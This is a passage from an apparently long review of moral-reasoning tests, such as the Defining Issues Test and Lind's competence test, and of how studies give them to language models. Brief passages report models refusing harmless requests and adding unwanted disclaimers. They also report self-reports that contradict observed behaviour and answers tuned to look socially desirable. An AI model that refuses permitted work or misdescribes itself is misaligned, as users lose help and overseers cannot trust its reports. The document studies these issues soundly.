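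A survey taken at one time can't show the direction of influence. Moral development may lead people to liberal opinions, or liberal company may teach them to favour certain reasons on the DIT. Distinguishing these explanations would require following people over years to see whether their moral judgment or their politics changed first.

The sample also shows how reading ability can complicate a test of the political explanation. The researchers excluded anyone who was missing data on any variable or failed the DIT's consistency checks, which left 96 of the 167 people. Most of those excluded were over 60, and the researchers assumed they had found the materials difficult. If so, they tested the political explanation mainly on people who could manage the reading.

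The DIT2 study is a more informative comparison. In the imaginary case with one political dimension, controlling for the two ideology measures would reduce the DIT's correlation with the civil-liberties scale from .62 to about .43. In the DIT2 study, N2 still correlated about .50 with support for civil liberties after controlling for fundamentalism and conservatism, so N2 must have been only weakly correlated with the two controls. If the controls together correlated .50 with support for civil liberties, for example, their correlation with N2 would have been only about .12. Religious and political identity, as these scales measure them, therefore don't explain most of the link between N2 and support for civil liberties. The link may reflect moral judgment or a liking for the language of rights, which appears in both the test and the outcome scale.

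### What each side has to concede

The evidence contradicts Emler's claim that moral reasoning and political attitudes are the same thing, at least for DIT scores. A correlation of .65, at the top of the usual range, leaves 58 per cent of the variance in DIT scores unshared. Correcting for measurement error would still leave more than 40 per cent, assuming a reliability of .80 for the DIT and .93 for the political measure. The correlation also varies with how researchers measure politics. Using data from after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Crowson, DeBacker and Thoma reported in 2007 that N2 scores were unrelated to a measure of conservatism and liberalism. That result would be very hard to explain if the DIT simply measured political identity. The bDIT's invariance across Republicans, Democrats and independents is weaker evidence, because tests of invariance would not detect a bias that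 affected all its questions equally.

Rest's group has to accept that conservatives can raise their P scores by answering as radicals, which limits what a low score means. A conservative student with a P score of 25 may still be able to follow a principled argument, and his teacher would need to ask him to explain one to find out. Researchers also can't assume that a bright 14-year-old with a high score has the moral judgment of a graduate student, or attribute differences between groups to moral development unless they have measured verbal ability. Rest's group should also stop counting correlations with civil-libertarian attitudes as evidence for the test, unless they hold after good controls for political outlook, because Emler's theory predicts the same correlations.

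## Judging an argument apart from its conclusion

A respondent's verdict on a dilemma, as well as her general political outlook, can affect how she rates the arguments about it. If she thinks Heinz should steal the drug, she may find a weak argument for the theft more convincing than a strong one against it. Her ratings would then mostly reflect her verdict.

Many DIT items are neutral, but the famine story's leading questions about the loving father and upholding the law suggest opposite answers. A respondent firmly against the theft may rank the law item first because it supports her view, and she then loses the four points she would have earned by ranking a postconventional item first.

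### Better reasons for one's own side

In 1989 Nisan and Koriat tested whether people give better reasons for the option they believe in. They gave 49 high school pupils aged 16 and 17 ten dilemmas, seven of them adapted from Kohlberg, and asked which of two actions was right in each. Four weeks later the pupils read eight of the dilemmas again, but now the main character had already decided what to do. In four, the character had chosen the action the pupil thought right, and in the other four, the opposite action. The pupils had to give the best justification they could for every decision. Two judges who didn't know what the pupils had chosen then scored the justifications by stage.

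The justifications averaged 336 points when the character had done what the pupil thought right and 313 when he had not (*p* < .005). A full stage is 100 points on Kohlberg's scale, so the difference was about a quarter of a stage. In the Heinz dilemma, pupils who approved of the theft averaged 344 when they had to defend it and 301 when they had to defend doing without the drug. The difference was in the same direction in seven of the eight dilemmas.

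The pupils' scores also depended on which action they had to defend. In every dilemma, pupils gave higher-stage justifications for one of the two options, whether or not they favoured it. These options were only slightly more popular than the others, chosen by 55 per cent of pupils on average. In 1986, De Vries and Walker had similarly found that even supporters of capital punishment gave higher-stage reasons against it than for it. Anyone comparing the quality of arguments for different conclusions therefore has to consider that one conclusion may be easier to defend at a high stage.

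Nisan and Koriat think that people choose the option for which they can find the highest-stage reasons. They admit that they can't rule out that people choose first and then try harder to justify their choice. But they argue that even then, the pupils must have used something like Kohlberg's order to tell better reasons from worse ones. This doesn't follow, because a pupil who had already thought more about her own side, or wrote more in its defence, could have received a higher score without comparing any reasons.

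The pupils wrote their own justifications, so the experiment was a production task and provides no direct evidence about ratings. It does suggest one way a respondent's verdict could affect them. Rest's group expects DIT respondents who read a fragment of an argument to fill in the rest, and a respondent can probably do this better when the fragment supports her own conclusion. She might then rate it highly because she has filled in more of the argument, and not just because she likes its conclusion. Either way, she would rate two arguments of the same stage differently if they supported different conclusions, and a researcher could discover this only by showing her both.

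### Lind's Moral Competence Test

Georg Lind designed his Moral Competence Test around this comparison. He developed it in the 1970s as the Moral Judgment Test and later renamed it. *Making Human Traits Visible, Objectively and Validly, through Experimentally Designed Questionnaires* (Lind, 2021) describes the procedure. The respondent reads two stories about a difficult decision. For each story, the respondent says whether the decision was right, then rates six arguments for it and six against it from −4 (reject) to +4 (accept). The six arguments on each side represent Kohlberg's six stages. The test takes about 15 minutes, according to the reference page *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*.

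The respondent thus gives 24 ratings, four for each stage, and two of those four are for arguments against her own view. If she rates arguments only by whether they support her, every stage will get the same average rating. The C-score, where C stands for competence, is the percentage of the variation in her ratings that the stage of the arguments explains:

*C = 100 × variation between stages ÷ total variation.*

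To calculate the total variation, we square the distance of each of the 24 ratings from their overall average and add up the results. For the variation between stages, we replace each rating with the average for its stage and do the same calculation.

Suppose that Anna and Ben each give the same ratings in both stories, so that the table needs to show only one story.

| Stage | Anna: her own side | Anna: other side | Anna: average | Ben: his own side | Ben: other side | Ben: average |
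|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | −4 | −3.5 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 2 | −2 | −3 | −2.5 | 2 | −4 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | −1 | −0.5 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 | 4 | −2 | 1 |
| 6 | 4 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 | −2 | 1 |

Anna's and Ben's ratings both have an overall average of 0. Anna's total variation over the two stories is 156, of which 150 is between stages, so her C-score is 96. Ben's total is 232, of which only 16 is between stages, so his C-score is 7. The same calculation for the two sides instead of the six stages shows that side explains 4 per cent of the variation in Anna's ratings and 93 per cent in Ben's.

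Ben does respond to the quality of arguments. On each side, he rates Stages 5 and 6 above Stages 3 and 4, and those above Stages 1 and 2. A test based only on the order of his average ratings would barely distinguish him from Anna. But he rates the worst argument for his own view above the best argument against it, and in a discussion this would matter more than his mild preference for higher stages.

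Average C-scores are rarely above 30, so most groups are much closer to Ben than to Anna. Lind concludes that most people judge arguments mostly or even solely by whether they agree with them. He also cites experiments Keasey published in 1974, in which most people seemed to have little ability to judge arguments by their quality. But a low C-score alone doesn't show that someone took sides. The remaining variation could also come from differences between the two stories, the wording of individual arguments or careless answers. To attribute it to side-taking, researchers have to calculate how much of the variation is explained by which side the arguments are on, as we did for Ben.

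### Why Lind calls it a competence

Lind defines moral competence as the ability to solve problems and conflicts on the basis of moral principles, through thinking and discussion, instead of through violence, deceit or deference to others. A person who can't see any merit in her opponents' arguments will find such a discussion difficult. In slides about the test, Lind associates a high C-score with "rationality", using arguments to examine one's decision, and a low one with "rationalisation", using arguments to defend it.

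He also says that the DIT and similar tests lack a moral task, something a respondent can try and fail to do. Rating opposing arguments fairly is such a task. His best evidence that it requires an ability comes from attempts to fake scores. Emler's students could raise their P scores when told to answer as radicals, but the same kind of instruction did not raise people's C-scores.

This is less impressive than it sounds if the instruction was to adopt another political outlook. A conservative who answers as a radical will favour different arguments, but she may favour them as strongly as she favoured her own, which would leave her C-score unchanged. A harder test would be to ask people to answer as an impartial judge who has to ignore his own opinion. If they still couldn't raise their scores, that would be strong evidence that the task requires an ability they lack.

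A low score doesn't always mean that someone has failed at the task, because respondents rate how far they accept or reject an argument, not how good it is. Suppose Ben is certain that a decision was wrong. He may rationally reject an argument for the decision because he believes its conclusion is false, even while admitting that the argument is the best one available. His rating of −2 might mean "clever but mistaken", but it would affect his C-score in the same way as a refusal to listen.

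Lind further claims that the test measures people by their own moral principles, whereas the DIT measures them by an external standard. This is only partly true. He doesn't give points for preferring Stage 6, but he uses Kohlberg's stages to decide in advance which arguments belong together. A respondent might judge all 24 arguments by how much they focus on the consequences for everyone affected. If such arguments occur at several stages, she will get a low score even though she has applied her own principle perfectly.

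### What a high score can hide

Anna would also have scored 96 if she had rated the arguments by how educated they sounded. Lind's design separates an argument's stage from the side it supports, because each stage appears equally often on both sides. But if the higher-stage arguments are worded more abstractly in both stories, we can't tell from the score whether a person is responding to the stage or the wording. Experts on Kohlberg's theory checked that each argument represented its stage, which is different from matching the arguments' wording. Boom and colleagues tried to match the wording for their sorting task.

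The C-score also does not depend on the order in which someone ranks the stages. If we reverse the sign of every rating Anna gave, she will prefer Stage 1 to all the others and reject Stage 6, but her C-score will still be 96. Someone who gives +1 to all four Stage 3 arguments and 0 to everything else gets a perfect 100. Researchers therefore also need to look at the average rating of each stage.

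Lind reports that almost all studies have found that people prefer the stages in Kohlberg's order. Six stages can be ordered in 720 ways, so the probability of getting the predicted order by chance is 1 in 720. This rules out chance, but not a preference for how the higher-stage arguments sound.

In *The Dual Aspect Model of Moral Behavior*, Lind takes another prediction from Piaget, who thought that the emotional and cognitive aspects of behaviour develop in parallel. People with higher C-scores should therefore prefer the higher stages more clearly. Lind reports that every study has supported this, but the way the C-score is calculated makes it likely anyway. Anna's C-score is higher than Ben's partly because her average ratings range from −3.5 to 3.5, while his range only from −1 to 1. As long as most people prefer the higher stages at all, those with high C-scores will tend to prefer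 them more clearly.

### How far to trust one person's score

The C-score depends on only 24 ratings, so a single mistake can change it a great deal. If Anna misread one of the opposing Stage 6 arguments and gave it −4 instead of 3, her score would fall from 96 to 69.

Random answers are a bigger problem. Someone who ignores the arguments and marks the sheet at random has an expected C-score of about 22, three times the score of Ben, who read every argument. The expected score is well above 0 because the averages of six small groups of random numbers always differ somewhat, and with 24 ratings in six groups these differences account for 5/23 of the variation on average. About half of all random answer sheets would score above 20, and nearly a quarter above 30.

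Lind says that a C-score of about 20 is critical because, in experiments, only people who score higher show signs of acting on their own moral principles. Random answers would produce almost exactly the same score. Someone who scores 22 may therefore be starting to judge arguments by their quality, or may not have read them. A teaching programme could appear to succeed because bored students stopped taking sides and began to answer carelessly.

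Average scores for large groups are more informative, because a group that answered at random would average very close to 22 and would not put the stages in any particular order. Lind says researchers should use the test to study methods and programmes, never to evaluate individuals.

He gives no reliability coefficient in his 2021 account of the test, and he rejects the usual reasons for wanting one. In his view, people who answer similar questions differently may have a more complex attitude, so it is wrong to treat the difference as random error. He also objects that test designers make their tests look reliable by removing items that don't fit their statistical model. Both points are reasonable, but they don't help a researcher who needs to know whether a student whose score rose from 18 to 27 would score about as high on a second test. Retesting the same students after a week would at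 least show how much their scores vary when little has happened to them.

### Evidence from other researchers

Lind cites brain scans by Kristin Prehn's team as evidence that the C-score doesn't just measure skill with language. People with lower scores showed longer activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when they worked on moral problems, but not linguistic ones. If low scorers just had more trouble with language, we would expect a difference on the linguistic problems too. But we can't tell from this result whether high scorers understood the moral arguments better or just found them easier to rate.

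Rest and colleagues calculated Lind's index from DIT answers and report that it was no improvement on the P score. This is weak evidence against Lind's own test, because the DIT doesn't contain matched arguments for and against each decision. Without them, the index can't measure whether someone can appreciate arguments for the other side.

Biggs and Colesante did a more relevant study in 2015, with 772 people in two American samples. According to their abstract in *Moral Competence Test (MCT)*, people's ratings of the arguments met Lind's own criteria, such as following the order of the stages. But among people with similar preferences for the stages, those with higher C-scores were more dogmatic and had less democratic attitudes, the opposite of what we would expect from a competence for discussion.

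Lind could object to this comparison, because he regards preference and competence as inseparable aspects of the same behaviour. Holding preferences constant removes much of what gives people a high C-score. The remaining differences in C-score mainly reflect how little anything other than stage affects people's ratings, so the link with dogmatism makes sense. For example, an appeal to the law might be a strong argument in one story and irrelevant in the other. A thoughtful respondent would rate it differently in each, which would lower her C-score, while someone who always approves of appeals to the law would keep a high one.

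There is less evidence on impartiality, which should be the test's strength. Faiciuc (2023) compared several measures of moral reasoning with indicators of impartial benevolence, or concern for others regardless of who they are. A preference for the highest-level arguments on a different questionnaire, rather than the C-score, was the measure most closely related to all of these indicators. Faiciuc asks for better measures of impartiality, and for larger and more varied samples before anyone relies on this result.

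## Language models as test-takers

The DIT needs no interviewer or scorer, so it is easy to give to a language model. A researcher puts a story and its twelve items into a prompt, and the model writes back a verdict, ratings and ranks. Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave the test to seven models in *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, got a P score of 55.68, which they considered equivalent to a typical graduate student's. Newer models have long since replaced all seven, which date from 2020 to 2023, so the scores are mainly of historical interest. But a newer model's score would be hard to interpret for the same reasons.

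### Seven models on nine dilemmas

The researchers used five of the six original DIT dilemmas. They left out the sixth, about a doctor who could give a suffering patient an overdose of painkillers, because most of the models wouldn't answer it. They also wrote four new dilemmas. In one, a software engineer has to choose between fixing a security bug and officiating at his best friend's wedding. In another, a teacher in northern India can rent a room near his school only if he hides from his vegetarian neighbours that he eats meat.

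Language models sometimes favour an option because of its place in a list. Tanmay and colleagues therefore presented every dilemma in 48 versions, combining eight orders of the twelve items with all six orders of the three verdicts (yes, no and can't decide). They then averaged the P scores.

PaLM-2, a Google model, didn't answer the dilemma about an escaped prisoner, so the table compares the models on the other eight.

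| Model | Mean P score on eight dilemmas |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 58.8 |
| ChatGPT, December 2022 | 56.4 |
| Llama2-Chat | 52.9 |
| PaLM-2 | 52.2 |
| ChatGPT, July 2023 | 51.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 49.5 |
| GPT-3 | 31.2 |
| Random ranking | 31.3 |

GPT-3 scored 29.84 across all nine dilemmas, while random ranking would score 30.56. GPT-3 could not handle the full prompt, so Tanmay and colleagues asked it only for a verdict and its top four items. Even then, it often chose the items listed first, third, fifth and seventh, regardless of their content. They conclude that GPT-3 can't reason about morality or follow complex instructions. The second conclusion undermines the first, because the test can't measure GPT-3's moral reasoning if GPT-3 can't follow the instructions.

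The other six models clearly responded to something in the items, since the researchers had shuffled the order and random choices would have scored about 31. As with human respondents, the models could have been responding to the reasoning or the wording.

### Comparing the models with people

Tanmay and colleagues compare the models with typical human P scores of 40 to 46 for college students and average adults, and 53 to 63 for graduate students. Those people had answered the original DIT, but four of the nine dilemmas given to the models were new. Each author wrote one new dilemma. All the authors then independently assigned its items to Kohlberg's stages, discussed disagreements, and rewrote any item they couldn't agree on. This is a reasonable way to check the stages, but no human scores on the new dilemmas were available for comparison.

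The average score depends greatly on which dilemmas it includes. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) reports three models' scores on each dilemma, so we can average the scores for the old and new dilemmas separately.

| Model | Five DIT dilemmas | Four new dilemmas | All nine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
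| Llama2-Chat | 38.4 | 62.0 | 48.9 |
| ChatGPT | 39.6 | 58.7 | 48.1 |
| Random ranking | 28.3 | 33.3 | 30.6 |

GPT-4 scores in the graduate range on either set of dilemmas. The new dilemmas account for much of the apparent equality of ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat with college students. On the five dilemmas that people had also answered, these two models score just below the college range and only 10 or 11 points above random ranking.

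The new items may be easier to tell apart by their wording. One item in Timmy's story asks whether he should follow his "conscience and moral values of honesty and integrity" and fix the bug. Others ask whether he will get a bonus, or should have fun at the wedding and get some gifts. A model needs very little understanding of principles to pick the one that sounds more moral. All three models scored between 67 and 72 on this dilemma. Several of the dilemma's items also name the action they support, unlike the neutral fragments in the original DIT, so a model that answers that Timmy should fix the bug may rank them highly for that reason alone.

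Items that sound lofty but are meaningless could have shown whether the models were choosing answers by how they sound. Tanmay and colleagues explain the purpose of these items but give no score for them when discussing their results. Khandelwal and colleagues say they ignored irrelevant items in their analysis. The four new dilemmas don't seem to contain any meaningless items. The published human averages normally come from samples screened with such items, so a fair comparison would apply the same cut-off to each of a model's 48 answer sheets and report how many failed.

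### Familiar dilemmas and other languages

A model may also do well on the DIT because its training data included discussions of the dilemmas. The Heinz story is in many textbooks, often with sample answers sorted by stage. The test's own items are harder to find, because researchers have to buy them. Tanmay and colleagues wrote new dilemmas partly to rule out prior exposure, and GPT-4 averaged the same on the old and new sets. But random ranking scores five points higher on the new dilemmas, so GPT-4 was 27 points above chance on the old ones and 22 on the new. That difference could reflect prior exposure, but with so few dilemmas, and scores that ranged from 31 to 87, it could easily be accidental.

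The multilingual study offers another way to check for exposure. Khandelwal and colleagues translated the nine dilemmas with Google Translate, and native speakers confirmed that the translations preserved the meaning. If GPT-4 had learned from English discussions of the old dilemmas, translation should have lowered its scores more on those than on the new ones. It did in all five languages.

| Language | Five DIT dilemmas | Four new dilemmas | All nine |
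|---|---|---|---|
| English | 55.6 | 55.8 | 55.7 |
| Spanish | 49.8 | 59.5 | 54.1 |
| Russian | 48.2 | 59.6 | 53.3 |
| Chinese | 44.1 | 56.1 | 49.4 |
| Swahili | 42.9 | 53.0 | 47.4 |
| Hindi | 35.2 | 51.4 | 42.4 |

On the Heinz dilemma alone, GPT-4's score fell from 64 in English to 34 in Chinese and 27 in Hindi. But in Chinese, the other two models, ChatGPT and Llama2-Chat, lost more on the new dilemmas than on the old ones. The new items may also be easier to translate, because words like "conscience" and "honesty" are common in every language, whereas a subtle fragment about the basis of social cooperation can easily lose its meaning. Exposure is therefore a plausible explanation for some of GPT-4's English score, but these results don't establish it.

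Khandelwal and colleagues interpret the lower scores in Hindi and Swahili as weaker moral reasoning. This assumes that the test measures the same thing in every language, which the scores alone can't establish. A model that reads Hindi poorly may score low because it misunderstands the items. ChatGPT's reported Hindi average of 25.6 also appears to count an unanswered dilemma as zero. Without that dilemma, the average would be 28.8, still slightly below the 31.3 expected from random ranking.

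GPT-4's overall P scores in English and Russian were only 2.4 points apart, yet its verdicts differed most between those two languages. The DIT ignores verdicts by design, so two sets of rankings from the same model may score as equally "principled" yet accompany opposite advice about what to do.

### ChatGPT on the short test

In *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education*, Han (2023) gave the bDIT, the multiple-choice version of the DIT, to the free version of ChatGPT in 2023 and compared its score with those of 1,596 undergraduates. ChatGPT chose the postconventional option in 11 of the 24 questions, for a P score of 45.83. This put it at the 40th percentile of the undergraduates, whose median was 50.

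This avoids the problem of different dilemmas, but it was a single trial. A respondent choosing at random among the three options would give 11 or more postconventional answers about 14 per cent of the time, so the score alone can't rule out that ChatGPT was guessing.

Han also asked ChatGPT to explain its verdicts, and the explanations were more informative. ChatGPT defended Heinz's theft on the grounds of preserving life and moral duty, but its verdict on the escaped prisoner was that a neighbour should report him because the law must be upheld. Han then had it read Martin Luther King's *Letter from Birmingham Jail*, draw out the moral lessons, and use them to reconsider the prisoner's case. ChatGPT changed its verdict, citing rehabilitation and mercy.

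Han takes this as possible evidence of moral learning. It also resembles Emler's experiment, in which conservative students raised their P scores by answering as radicals. In both cases the researcher indicated which outlook to adopt, and the respondent found reasons that suited it. A multiple-choice score could not have shown that ChatGPT can produce such reasons. But if one letter can change its reasoning about a case, a P score from a single conversation may reflect that conversation more than any lasting tendency of the model.

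### Whether the test can transfer to models

Most of the evidence for the DIT's validity concerns people's lives, such as the rise in their scores as they grow up and go through college. The nearest equivalent for models comes from the study by Tanmay and colleagues, in which larger and newer models tended to score higher, although the July 2023 version of ChatGPT scored lower than its predecessor. A preference for educated phrasing could also explain this trend, because developers train models on large amounts of educated writing and then reward answers that people like.

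It isn't clear what would count as a sample of respondents when language models take the test. Measurement invariance is a relation between groups, and a single model is not a group. Running one model 48 times produces 48 answer sheets from one respondent, so the spread of their scores can't be compared with the spread among 48 students. Some researchers create a sample by telling a model to play many characters, while others treat each model as one individual and test dozens of models.

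Several recent studies have examined whether human questionnaires other than the DIT work on language models. Their results apply to the DIT only by analogy, but the problems they found would affect a P score in predictable ways.

### Answers that depend on order

Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models questionnaires on sexism, racism and morality. The morality questionnaire was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which the experiment on absolute wording also drew on. They presented each item separately, then made one change at a time by rewording the item, reversing the order of the answer options, or ending the prompt with a question mark instead of a colon. The table shows the share of answers to the morality questionnaire that stayed exactly the same for five of the models.

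| Model | Item reworded | Options reversed | Punctuation changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | .63 | .72 | .92 |
| Mistral-Large | .55 | .69 | .95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | .62 | .62 | .67 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | .56 | .47 | .97 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | .64 | .40 | .88 |

Rewording is a fairly mild problem, because it also changes people's answers. Jung and colleagues gave both versions to 144 Americans, and most models were about as consistent as these participants. Reversing the options should make little difference to anyone who reads them, yet no model kept more than 72 per cent of its answers. This count is strict, since it treats a move from "slightly agree" to "somewhat agree" the same as a switch from agreement to disagreement.

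The effect of changing punctuation helps to separate order effects from random variation. Qwen 2.5 72B kept 97 per cent of its answers when only the punctuation changed, but was less consistent when the options were reordered. Gemini 2.5 Pro changed a third of its answers when only the punctuation changed, and reversing the options made it only slightly less consistent, so most of its inconsistency was probably not caused by option order.

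GPT-3's tendency to choose items by position can change its P score. In the famine story, the three items that look postconventional are numbers 7, 11 and 12. A model that always ranks the first, third, fifth and seventh items in that order, regardless of their content, would pick only one of the three, in fourth place, and score 10. If the researcher printed the items in reverse, item 12 would come first and the model would score 40.

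Averaging over many orders, as Tanmay and colleagues did, prevents such accidents, but choosing by position still pulls the average towards the score for random ranking. Suppose a model scores 70 when it responds to the content of the items, but chooses by position in four prompts out of ten. Its average will be about 54, almost the same as if it always responded to content but preferred postconventional items a little less strongly. Tanmay and colleagues report that every model's answers varied considerably from run to run, so GPT-4's 55.68 could have come from either pattern. Publishing the score for each order would help to distinguish them.

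### Consistent answers without a consistent trait

Models can also answer so consistently that they appear to have stable traits. Song, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Human Psychometric Questionnaires Mischaracterize LLM Behavior*, gave eight open models two well-known questionnaires, one on values and one on personality. The value or trait that an item was meant to measure explained 53 per cent of the variation in the models' answers on the values questionnaire and 49 per cent on the personality questionnaire. If people answered this way, we would take it as a sign that the items measure real traits.

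Song and colleagues suspected that the models recognised what each item was meant to measure. When asked directly whether an item measured a given value or trait, the models were usually right, with average accuracy scores of .69 to .83 on the four questionnaires tested. The researchers then rewrote the items to make their purpose less obvious. For instance, "is talkative" became a description of someone who keeps a conversation going after others have run out of things to say. With the rewritten items, the share of variation explained by the trait fell from 49 to 24 per cent on the personality questionnaire. On the values questionnaire it fell only from 53 to 43 per cent, and the evidence for that drop was weaker (*p* = .08).

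Instruction tuning, the training that teaches a model to follow requests, seems to strengthen this effect for values. In four pairs of models, the value being measured accounted for 61 per cent of the variation in the tuned versions' answers to the original values items, compared with 42 per cent for the untuned versions. The difference disappeared when the items' purpose was less obvious.

A model could recognise DIT items in the same way. A test of moral reasoning would clearly reward ranking "What values are going to be the basis for social cooperation?" above a question about a greedy rich man. If developers have trained a model to give answers that people approve of, it may rank the first item highly for that reason. Its P score would then be high and very consistent, even if it never used such principles when giving advice. The same training could raise N2 even more, because N2 also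 rises when respondents rate personal-interest items low, as a model trained to avoid sounding selfish would.

Models may also differ from each other in ways that the questionnaires weren't designed to measure. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) collected the answers of 50 models to 45 questionnaires on subjects such as personality, empathy, values and well-being. They gave each model one score per questionnaire and applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures the most variation between respondents. This first component accounted for 47.1 per cent of the variance between models, and the second for only 12 per cent.

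The first component separated models that more readily agreed with statements about feelings and bodily sensations from models that more readily agreed with statements that make a person look good. Plisiecki and colleagues confirmed this by having three psychology students rate 300 items without seeing the models' answers. Both properties predicted how closely an item was related to the component, and social desirability was the stronger predictor. However, the six properties the students rated together explained only 22 per cent of the differences between items. We would need people's answers to the same 45 questionnaires to know how unusual a component of this size is.

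The DIT doesn't ask respondents about their feelings, so the part of the component that concerns feelings may have little effect on a P score, but social desirability could have a large one. Two models might get P scores of 45 and 60 because the second has learned to choose answers that make it look better, and a researcher who looked only at the DIT would conclude that the second model had reached a higher level of moral development.

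Combining scores across dilemmas also makes sense only if the dilemmas measure something in common. In English, GPT-4 scored 87 on the dilemma about a school newspaper but 31 on the one about the escaped prisoner. Without the newspaper dilemma, GPT-4's average over the other eight is 51.8, below the graduate range. A researcher who used only three of the original dilemmas could have reported anything from 42 to 69, depending on which three. People's scores also vary across dilemmas, but in large human samples we can check whether those who do well on one tend to do well on the others. A handful of models is far too few for that check, so it is unclear whether GPT-4's 55.68 describes a general tendency or just averages nine separate results.

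### Scores and behaviour

Questionnaires would still be useful if they predicted what models do. Jung and colleagues tested this by giving the models everyday tasks. For morality, they asked for advice on 227 dilemmas, such as whether to report a colleague's poor work. Another model, GPT-4o, classified whether the advice supported the relevant moral value, and its classifications matched human ones in 88 of 100 sampled cases. The correlation between models' questionnaire scores and their advice was negative or only weakly positive for each of the five moral foundations. On sexism and racism, models with better questionnaire scores tended to show more bias when they wrote reference letters or recommended neighbourhoods.

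The negative result for morality is weaker evidence against the questionnaire than it seems, because the models gave such similar advice. Their fairness scores ranged only from .59 to .71, and a single model's score could vary by several hundredths between runs. No questionnaire could reliably predict differences that small. The measure of sexist letters is also flawed because it counts "her" as a stereotypically feminine word, so a letter about a woman will contain more of these words even if it describes her without stereotypes.

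Song and colleagues used a different measure of behaviour. They took real questions that people had asked chatbots and advice columns, along with possible replies that earlier research had linked to particular values and traits, and calculated how likely each model was to write each reply. Rankings from long and short questionnaires had average correlations with each other of .74 for values and .77 for personality traits, but their average correlations with the rankings from the replies were only .11 to .31.

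People's questionnaire answers did predict which of these replies they found similar to their own thinking, so the two measures are at least somewhat related. Still, the probability a model assigns to a reply depends on the reply's wording as well as the values it expresses. A model may be unlikely to write a kind reply because the phrasing is unusual. Some of the disagreement could therefore come from the behavioural measure rather than the questionnaires.

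Human questionnaires may fail because their items cover the wrong things. Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tested this explanation by writing 300 items about things that models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unwanted disclaimers. He gave each item to 25 models, 30 times each. Their answers formed five factors, which he named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The test was excellent by the usual internal standards, with reliability coefficients of at least .93.

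Contreras then had 151 people rate samples of the models' ordinary answers on the same five qualities. The average correlation between the models' self-reports and the raters' scores was .09. Verbosity had the highest correlation, .40, but with only 25 models even that could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but the raters found it slightly more guarded than average. The raters' scores were reliable enough that correlations could have reached .55 to .78, so imprecise ratings can't explain the low average.

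Question format also mattered. Contreras measured the same tendencies with direct statements and with short scenarios that offered four responses, and the models' rankings on the two formats were unrelated (average correlation −.07). The long DIT and the bDIT also present the same considerations in different formats. Their scores correlate highly in people, but we can't assume that the two tests would rank models similarly.

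A P score without a demonstrated link to behaviour describes only which items a model ranks highly on the test. Tanmay and colleagues go much further by asking whether models that outscore human experts should one day replace judges and jurors. The same four researchers reached a more cautious, and better, conclusion in their multilingual study, where they warn that their work doesn't give sufficient grounds for using models to make moral judgments. To support a stronger conclusion, researchers would have to show that models with higher P scores also give more principled advice on cases presented without twelve ready-made considerations.

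DIT scores are modestly related to conduct in people too. But other evidence supports the human scores, such as their relation to moral comprehension, and much of it has no established counterpart for models.

### The case for questionnaires

Some researchers have found that questionnaires work reasonably well on models. Jung and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Serapio-García's team in which a personality test showed high reliability and validity for 8 of 18 models, and other research in which an anxiety questionnaire was acceptably reliable for 6 of 12. Reliability seems to depend on the model, so a researcher could check each model and use the scores only where the answers are stable.

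The personality study created its sample by adding various character descriptions to the prompts. The results show that a model can play a talkative or an anxious character consistently throughout a questionnaire, which is useful for simulating survey respondents. They are weaker evidence about how the model behaves without a character. Song and colleagues also found that demographic roles, such as an elderly person, changed models' answers to a values questionnaire in ways that resembled real differences between groups of people, but did not produce matching changes in the probabilities of the models' replies.

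Jung and colleagues did find some support for the tests. Models with higher sexism scores tended to have higher racism scores (a correlation of .47), as in people, and two other expected correlations also appeared. With 17 models, none of the three is quite large enough to be statistically significant on a two-sided test. And if all the questionnaires partly measure a model's tendency to give socially approved answers, we would expect sexism and racism scores to correlate anyway.

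The case for giving a model the DIT is strongest when the score is used to predict how the model will perform on a similar task. Suppose a hospital wants a model to read a list of considerations in a difficult case and mark the four that its ethics committee should discuss first. This is almost the same task as the DIT, so the model's rankings on similar cases would be direct evidence of how it will perform, provided they stay the same when the list is shuffled. The hospital would not need to assume that the model has reached a stage of moral development. It would still need to include some statements that sound impressive but mean nothing, to check whether the model selects them.

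## Human ratings of moral arguments written by language models

In several recent studies, people rate moral arguments, some of them written by language models, without knowing who wrote them. Researchers use the ratings to compare the authors. In the DIT, researchers instead use the ratings to learn about the person giving them, and they know in advance which kind of reasoning each item represents.

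A human rating of a moral argument measures the author's moral reasoning only if the rater is responding to the soundness of the reasons. Suppose a woman reads two answers on whether Heinz should steal the drug, one by a student and one by a language model, and judges the model's answer to have the more virtuous author. The model may have given sounder reasons, but she may instead have been swayed by more fluent prose, a verdict she already favoured, or her belief that a thoughtful person had written the answer.

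Adding raters averages out individual preferences but not shared ones. If formal prose impresses nearly everybody, 300 raters will favour the more formal author just as 30 would. Raters can also overlook real differences between good arguments. In the sorting study by Boom and colleagues, Dutch students did not reliably rank Stage 5 statements above Stage 4 ones, so a panel of similar people might not notice that one author reasoned at a higher stage than another.

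### Ten answers by students and ten by GPT-4

In 2000 the philosopher Colin Allen and two co-authors proposed a moral version of the Turing test, in which a judge tries to tell a computer's moral statements from a person's. A computer could fail this test by giving morally better answers than a person would, because those answers would stand out. Allen and his co-authors therefore also suggested a comparative version, in which the judge decides whose answers are more moral. Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, ran simplified forms of both with GPT-4. Their judges read short written answers and could not ask questions.

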